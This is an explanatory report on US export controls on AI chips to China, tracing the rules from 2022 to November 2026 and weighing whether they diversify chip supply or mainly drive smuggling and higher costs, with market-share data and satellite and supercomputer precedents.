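# Export controls on AI chips: do they diversify computing, or mainly raise smuggling and costs?

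## What do the controls restrict, and how have they changed?

Export controls on AI chips are US rules that forbid companies to ship advanced processors to China, and to some other buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced them in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since, sometimes loosening them. Their declared purpose is mainly military. BIS wrote in the original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The controls' effect on the wider market for computing power is disputed. One prediction is that they push buyers towards new chip makers, factories and suppliers, making the world less dependent on a few firms. The rival prediction is that they mainly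 create smuggling and make computing more expensive.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. AMD, also American, sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres. Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, is China's largest designer, and smaller Chinese designers include Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon.

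Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips of Nvidia and AMD, and SMIC is China's most advanced foundry. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. The foundries and memory makers depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

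Few AI chips are made in the United States, so a ban on shipments from American ports would achieve little. The US government's leverage comes from foreign chipmakers' dependence on American tools and design software. Its foreign direct product rules apply US law to goods made abroad if certain American technology, or equipment derived from it, was used to make them. A Taiwanese foundry that wants to keep using American tools therefore has to refuse a Chinese customer whose chip is above the limit. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) attributed the reach of one later version to the "pervasiveness of U.S. technology and software" along the whole manufacturing chain, and noted exemptions for certain countries, including some with equivalent controls of their own.

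### Controls on products and controls on companies

The October 2022 rule requires a licence to export any chip above a set performance to China, whoever the buyer is. The older Entity List restricts sales to named companies, and suppliers need a licence to sell them even fairly ordinary goods. Journalists often call such a listing a sanction, though strictly the term refers to the Treasury Department's freezing of assets and payments.

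The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, three years before the general chip controls, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2020 the government extended the restrictions on Huawei to chips made abroad with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei thus began turning to a Chinese foundry before the general controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot be the only cause.

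A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the listings to affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027.

### Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

Counting chips is misleading when one model is several times as fast as another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion such operations a second. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs about 296 trillion, so

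296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal sales of the H20 to China at 1,495,352 units, or 223,658 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, the running of finished models for users. The H20 looks weak in H100e because the unit leaves out memory and is better suited to measuring training.

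BIS's rules use a related measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,370.

### October 2022: the first limits, and the A800 and H800

BIS announced the controls on 7 October 2022, and the part covering chips took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect (the link through which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, which had been on open sale in China until then, met both thresholds. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

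The same package reached into Chinese chip factories. The announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covers supplies to plants in China that make any of the following:

- processors with the three-dimensional transistors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more

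BIS would review licence applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial, and those for foreign-owned plants case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support production at these plants.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. They did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100, but their links to other chips were slow enough to fall under the second limit. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year.

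### October 2023: a tighter test, and the H20

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped the interconnect test but kept the arithmetic limit, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without this limit, a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each under the threshold.

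BIS also began requiring a licence for any company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, to receive restricted chips anywhere in the world. It extended the licence requirement to more countries through which chips might travel, with a presumption of approval for most of them, and added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

The official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), includes businesses' complaints about compliance costs and their warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone and intended to keep them narrow. It defended acting quickly in 2022 by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

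Nvidia responded this time with the H20, which is slow enough at arithmetic to fall under the limits. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies bought it in far greater numbers than its predecessors.

| Nvidia chip | Legal sale in China | Estimated units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | until October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
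| H800 | until October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to guess China's share. Even so, the last three rows suggest that the 2023 rule did not reduce the computing power China legally imported each year. China received about 155,000 H100e from the A800 and H800 together in a year, and about 224,000 from the H20 in a little over a year. But Chinese customers needed many more chips to reach the H20 total, and buyers elsewhere could order the H200, which has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of an H20.

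### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, tools and foundries

Until the end of 2024, Chinese chip designers could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own processors. BIS restricted that trade in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published on 5 December. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the rule's limit. The rule also extended controls to more chipmaking equipment. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains that it created two further foreign direct product rules as well. The ban on Nvidia's best products gives Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic chips, but the restrictions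 on memory and tools make those chips harder to produce.

In January 2025, BIS issued a rule for foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because the chip comes from an approved designer. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its chip made in Taiwan under another firm's name.

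The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out the same week and was far broader. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### 2025 and 2026: the H20 stopped and freed, the H200 allowed

The US government next restricted the H20 itself. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the chip to China would require a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. It imposed the requirement by writing to the company, so no published rule records the change. Nvidia faced an immediate charge of $5.5 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July 2025 the US government let sales resume, but Beijing then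 restricted H20 imports.

President Donald Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, does not.

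The change opened a way to apply for a licence, subject to a long list of conditions. A seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its spring 2026 count because they seemed to be "in regulatory limbo".

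### November 2026: South-East Asia, Brazil and rented chips

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally use chips outside China through a cloud service, even if they could not legally buy them. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI still described such remote access as generally legal in April 2026. From November 2023, however, the seller needed a licence if a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary bought the chips itself. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure which rules still applied, so BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) summarises.

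On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these five countries, meaning that legally sold chips could be redirected to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. So an American cloud company can keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this rule, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

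A second requirement depends on who uses the chips and applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between them. The requirement also applies if an existing data centre takes on enough Chinese customers to exceed the threshold. BIS will review applications case by case.

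Renting abroad without a licence therefore remains possible only on a smaller scale, or for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and gave chip designers in certain countries fewer ways to show a foundry that their product is unrestricted.

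It is less clear how BIS will treat existing rentals. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier rentals contestable. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

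## What does each side predict, and what would test the predictions?

The two sides disagree about where a Chinese company's money will go if it wants Nvidia's best chips but cannot legally buy them. One side predicts that the money will go to Chinese chip designers, who will use it to catch up and eventually sell abroad. The other predicts that Chinese designers won't be able to make enough chips to fill the orders, so much of the money will go to smugglers or into higher prices.

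### How controls could create new suppliers

The best-known advocate of the first prediction is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. His company has lost sales to the controls, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but people outside Nvidia make it too. His fullest version comes from a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, and runs in four steps:

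1. A ban guarantees Chinese designers a market. Chinese companies would rather have Nvidia's chips, Huang says, but without them "you'll take the only choice you have".
2. The orders let those designers produce on a large scale, and the income pays for research into better chips.
3. Chinese developers adapt their software to the new chips. Nvidia's main protection against competitors is CUDA, its programming platform, and the many people who know how to use it. Huang puts half of the world's AI developers in China.
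4. Chinese companies publish many of their AI models for anyone to download. If these models run best on Chinese chips, users in India, Africa or the Middle East have a reason to buy the chips as well.

Huang regards this outcome as a defeat for the United States. People who worry about the world's dependence on Nvidia might welcome it.

Other versions of the argument are narrower. In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, the policy analyst James Lewis predicts a stronger Chinese chip industry but says little about software. He cites past cases, including American limits on encryption software and a refusal to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own. Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for boosting China's chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*. The think tank CNAS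 (2023) published a version about leverage: if China keeps buying American chips, the United States can still cut it off later, when doing so might matter more.

The essay *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chipmaking tools. Chinese chip factories were reluctant to use inferior domestic tools while they could buy the best foreign ones. The essay argues that the October 2022 controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have won.

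One of Patel's two objections in the interview was that software does not tie buyers to a chip for long, since Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work, and that users in poorer countries will want whatever runs best out of the box. If Huang is right about the work involved, Chinese companies that have moved to domestic chips will be slow to return to Nvidia, whereas if Patel is right, they can return as soon as both governments let them.

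Patel also objected that Chinese chips may not sell abroad, where buyers can compare them with Nvidia's. China's factories are at the 7-nanometre generation, while Nvidia will be moving to 1.6 nanometres (lower numbers mean newer technology, which fits more circuits in the same area). Huang answered that design counts for more than manufacturing. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times as good as the previous generation, although the transistors had improved by only about 75%.

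### How controls could produce shortages and smuggling

The opposing argument is that Chinese designers have eager customers but cannot supply them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes this case from production figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire wrote it in December 2025, just after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

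The argument begins with factory tools. Without the most advanced foreign machines, SMIC cannot move beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 of 2020. Memory is a second limit: by one estimate that McGuire cites, Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of high-bandwidth memory. (A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.)

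McGuire then considers a scenario in which these limits are much looser than most analysts believe, and Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei's output of computing power would still fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% to about 2%, because Nvidia would be making more chips and much faster ones. Chinese demand would also grow faster than Chinese supply.

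The rest of the argument is that a shortage on one side of a border raises prices there, so people can profit by smuggling chips across. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), a June Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes an industry observer who said that demand in China still exceeded supply. The report also treats recent smuggling cases as a sign of demand for Nvidia's chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) adds historical support from CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, and the article calls today's controls "similarly porous" and China a more adept target.

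McGuire may have been too pessimistic about Huawei on some details. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to surpass the H200 before the end of 2027, but industry analysts told the Associated Press that the Ascend 950 series was already roughly comparable by some measures. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. But even in McGuire's generous scenario, with two million Huawei chips in 2026, Huawei remained far behind Nvidia.

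Many people who expect shortages and smuggling still support the controls because they want to limit China's total computing power. McGuire considers Huawei's low output evidence that the policy works. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas writes that the aim was never a perfect embargo. Harithas argues that China can match today's largest American training clusters by combining smuggled, weakened and domestic chips, but that this approach will fail once a single leading model needs millions of chips. Such supporters see smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules more strictly. Senator Tim Scott took that position at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said the door "must be slammed shut", and listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around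 the controls.

### Why both predictions can come true

At the same hearing, Huang, the leading advocate of the first prediction, accepted part of the second. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

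Both predictions can be true at once, because the first is about how many suppliers share a market and the second is about how much computing power buyers get and what they pay. As an invented example, suppose buyers in one country want 100 units of computing power and get all of it from one foreign company. Economists measure market concentration with an index (HHI) that adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. With a single supplier, the index is at its maximum of 10,000.

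After a ban, suppose two domestic designers supply 20 and 10 units, and the foreign company's chips still provide 30, partly as weaker legal models and partly through smugglers. Buyers now have 60 units, and the suppliers' shares are 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%:

50² + 33.3² + 16.7² ≈ 3,900.

The market has become much less concentrated, but part of the fall in the concentration index comes from the largest supplier selling less. Buyers are 40 units short, so prices are likely to rise and smuggling is profitable.

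A company that cannot buy the chip it wants has five options, and it can use several at once.

| Option | Example | Does it add a chip designer? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a weaker legal chip | Nvidia's H20 | No | The buyer needs more chips for the same work |
| Buy a domestic chip | Huawei's Ascend | Yes | The buyer has to adapt its software |
| Buy a smuggled chip | An Nvidia chip resold through an intermediary | No | The price includes the smuggler's risk |
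| Rent chips abroad | Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre | Usually not | Computing may spread to new places and owners |
| Do with less | A model that needs less memory | No | Demand for every supplier's chips falls |

Only buying domestic chips reliably brings business to a new chip designer. The weaker, smuggled and rented chips are mostly Nvidia's, so a Chinese company can get around the controls and still depend on Nvidia as much as before. The November 2026 rule has since restricted chip rental.

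Doing with less is the hardest option to measure. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from the AI model host Hugging Face, suggests that a shortage of chips encouraged several money-saving techniques at Chinese AI companies, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. The article presents this as likely rather than proven, and a company with plenty of chips would also have reason to cut its costs. It also reports that Ant Group mixed its options, training its Ling model on a combination of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips.

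### Four meanings of "decentralised"

People who ask whether the controls have decentralised computing may have any of these in mind:

- **More designers:** more companies design competitive AI chips.
- **More factories:** more foundries and memory makers can produce them.
- **More locations:** the chips run in more countries.
- **More owners:** more companies or governments own and operate the chips.

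One kind of decentralisation can occur without the others. If a new Malaysian cloud company fills a data centre with Nvidia chips, it adds an owner and perhaps a location, but Nvidia still designs the chips and TSMC still makes them. Huawei's growth doesn't necessarily add a new manufacturer either. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

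The result also depends on whether one measures the Chinese market or the world market. If Huawei took over Nvidia's position in China, Chinese buyers would be as dependent on one company as before, but the world would have gained a second large supplier.

### What evidence would separate the predictions?

A fall in the concentration index among Chinese buyers would support the first prediction, especially if several designers were growing and Chinese foundries were making their chips in volume. Sales of these chips outside China, to buyers who could also get Nvidia's, would be stronger evidence, because a Chinese company may buy an Ascend only because it can't get anything better.

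The second prediction would gain support if smuggled chips remained a large part of China's supply and Chinese chipmakers still couldn't fill their orders. It also implies that the same chip should cost more in China than elsewhere. A worldwide price rise would be weak evidence about the controls' effect, because the AI boom is raising demand everywhere.

Relaxing the controls should also show whether buyers have found domestic chips a satisfactory replacement or were using them only until they could return to Nvidia. The United States did relax its rules for the H20 and H200, but Beijing imposed restrictions of its own, so Chinese companies' low purchases since then may reflect their government's wishes more than their own. McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 mainly to bargain for better chips. If so, the refusal is little evidence of how good the domestic ones are.

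All these tests need an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. China set up its "Big Fund" for semiconductors in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says the priority rose further after 2018, and describes the American export controls on two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in April 2018 and Huawei in 2019, as a landmark for Chinese policymakers. Some of the Chinese industry's growth since 2022 would therefore have happened anyway. Patel made a similar point when he told Huang that strong Chinese competitors emerged in electric cars and smartphones even though Tesla and Apple sold freely in China. *Innovation under Pressure* disagrees, calling it a mistake to think that China always pursued self-reliance in chips aggressively.

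Two earlier American restrictions have had longer to play out, and both show how difficult the counterfactual is.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the United States began regulating commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Congress had ordered the change after accusing American companies of helping China investigate failed rocket launches. Manufacturers needed approval even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer, so the rules burdened buyers in friendly countries as well as in China.

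American manufacturers quickly lost orders. They won 75% of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). Over the whole of 2000, European manufacturers won 16 orders and American manufacturers won 13, according to the magazine Flight International. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue also fell, from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to a government study cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). The same study estimated that lost foreign sales averaged $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006.

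Satellites that needed no American export licence took about three years to reach the market and six to reach orbit. Alcatel Space of France began advertising these "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. China also developed its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold satellites based on it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

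The gain in diversity was modest. Three American and two European companies still dominated the business in the mid-2000s. Most of the lost orders went to existing European manufacturers, though China also began exporting.

Scholars and officials disagree about how much of this the rules caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. John Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) also cites the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted several satellite operators, and notes that the American share of revenue had recovered to 69% by 2013, when the rules still applied.

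Hoffner also objects that the industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so the figures for the early 2000s partly reflect sales made before the rules changed. This delay does not explain the drop in new contracts in 2000. But Flight International counted only 29 orders that year, so a few decisions could shift the percentages considerably.

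The best-known case of substitution was partly a case of evasion. Hoffner reports that a State Department investigation found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite had always contained controlled American parts. Aeroflex, a New York supplier, and some other American companies had failed to get the licences they needed. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the whole line by 2013.

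The effect on China was also mixed. Peter B. de Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, judges that the rules did not slow China's rocket development but did hold back its sales of launches to other countries. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, which applies the satellite case to AI, concludes that such controls tend to delay a determined rival and weaken with time. It finds that they work best where a few places dominate the supply chain. That describes AI chips better than satellites, because Europe already had capable satellite manufacturers in 1999. Developing a replacement for Nvidia's chips should therefore take longer than developing one for American satellites.

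### Intel processors and Sunway TaihuLight

The second precedent is closer to AI chips. In February 2015 the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) believed China was using the machines in work on nuclear explosives. Intel applied for a licence to keep supplying processors, but the government refused, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

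Tianhe-2 was then the world's fastest supercomputer. Its operators had planned to double its size during 2015, to a peak of 110 petaflops, with more Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

Sixteen months after the listing, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took the top place. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, nearly three times Tianhe-2's result. It ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors, each about as fast as Intel's latest comparable chip.

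Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500 ranking, came close to describing TaihuLight as a rapid response to the ban. He told the conference blog SC16 (2016) that China had invested heavily in supercomputing research after the ban and was replacing Intel's processors with its own designs. Michael Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the ban had prompted a more concerted national effort but probably had not affected TaihuLight's schedule, because the machine was already due to get the new Chinese processor.

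The chip's history supports Feldman's view. The Sunway line began with a processor in 2006, according to the Chinese trade publication JW Insights, and a later version ran a supercomputer in 2011. The ban may have increased funding afterwards, but the project that produced TaihuLight was already well under way. Tianhe-2, the machine that lost its Intel chips, did worse, and its upgrade was still not ready in June 2016.

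TaihuLight also had slow memory, a weakness that today's Chinese AI chips partly share. On HPCG, a benchmark that moves a lot of data, it reached 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3% of its peak speed. Tianhe-2, an older machine with Intel processors, was faster, reaching 1.1% of a lower peak, or about 0.6 petaflops.

The new supply was not very diverse either. TaihuLight showed that one Chinese research organisation could design a competitive supercomputer processor, which is far from a market where many buyers choose among many suppliers. Evasion also continued. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) reports that NUDT had kept procuring goods since 2015 under another university's name, using four addresses not on the list.

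The United States later extended its restrictions to the Chinese alternatives. In April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* listed the supercomputing centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight, and the chip companies Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium.

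## Do Chinese buyers now use more kinds of AI chip?

Chinese buyers now use more kinds of AI chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of China's AI chip market before the export controls. By the first half of 2026, its share had fallen to 34%, according to the research firm IDC. Huawei had 28%, and about ten smaller companies shared most of the rest. The change looks much smaller when the chips are weighted by computing power.

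### What IDC counted

IDC's report, which Reuters saw in October 2026, counts accelerators shipped to data centres in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main figures, and the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026) gives the total, 2.008 million chips. IDC counted about 4 million for all of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives matching figures for 2025 and includes more of the smaller companies, but credits them to another research firm, TrendForce.

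| Designer | Units, all of 2025 | Share | Units, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 410,000 | 10% | about 385,000 | 19% |

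The approximate figures for 2026 are calculated from the percentages. T-Head's exact count comes from *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), a newspaper report on the financial site 东方财富网. The report also gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000 chips for Moore Threads, one of the "others".

The six-month total is almost exactly half the 2025 total, so the number of chips reaching Chinese data centres had stopped growing. Other designers' gains mostly replaced Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, which implies that it shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese designers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier, and Cambricon shipped nearly as many chips in six months as in the whole of 2025. T-Head kept shipping at its 2025 pace.

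Chinese buyers are also using more types of processor. Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run many kinds of program. Huawei, Cambricon and several others design chips for neural networks, giving up some flexibility for efficiency. These non-GPU accelerators outsold GPUs in China for the first time in the first half of 2026, selling 1.016 million units.

### The puzzle of Nvidia's 678,000 chips

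IDC's figure of 34% for Nvidia's market share is hard to reconcile with what the company says. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was "zero", and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

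The H200 probably explains little of it. Nvidia has delivered some to Chinese customers, but its executives put the revenue at less than 1% of its data-centre sales. Another possible explanation is the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. Several Chinese companies had begun testing it but stopped in September 2025 after their government objected, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

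Smuggled chips could account for some of the total, but probably not most of it. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 312,000 H100s in 2025. At that rate, six months of smuggling would supply at most about 156,000 chips as fast as the H100 or faster, less than a quarter of IDC's figure. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range would account for well under half of IDC's figure. The rest may be older stock and cheaper cards that fall below the American limits, but IDC's published figures are not enough to tell.

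### Why other estimates differ

Several research firms and banks put Chinese designers much further ahead than IDC does.

| Estimate | Period | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, all data-centre accelerators | 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| IDC, same measure | First half of 2026 | at least 34% (Nvidia alone) | at most 66% |
| Bernstein, AI chips | 2025 | about 40% (Nvidia alone) | about 40% (Huawei alone) |
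| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | about 8% (Nvidia alone) | about 50% (Huawei alone) |
| TrendForce, AI servers | 2025 | 34% | 66% |
| TrendForce forecast, AI servers | 2026 | 21% | 79% |
| TrendForce forecast, high-end chips | 2026 | just over 10% | nearly 90% |
| Morgan Stanley forecast, self-sufficiency | 2026 | 55% | 45% |

The forecast of nearly 90% comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August. It covers all of 2026 and only high-end chips, so it would leave out cheaper Nvidia cards that IDC may include. It also depends on how many H200s reach China. In December 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to allow H200 exports, TrendForce (2025) expected imported chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325 to take nearly 30% of the high-end market and domestic chips about 50%. By August it considered H200 deliveries "highly uncertain".

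Timing cannot explain the whole gap, because the firms also disagree about 2025, which is over. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce figures for AI servers that put foreign suppliers' share at 34% that year. IDC puts the combined share of Nvidia and AMD at 59%. The firms must be counting different things. TrendForce's "AI servers" may exclude some of the machines IDC counts, or one firm may be including estimates of chips that never passed through official channels.

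Shares of spending and shares of units can also differ, because a large training chip costs many times as much as a small card for running models. In a mid-2026 survey, Chinese executives said domestic products made up 30% of their AI accelerator budgets and expected 46% over the following 12 months, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. The survey covered 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies (Fortune, 2026). It is therefore weak evidence about the large cloud companies, which buy the most chips, but it suggests that ordinary businesses still spend more on foreign chips than on Chinese ones.

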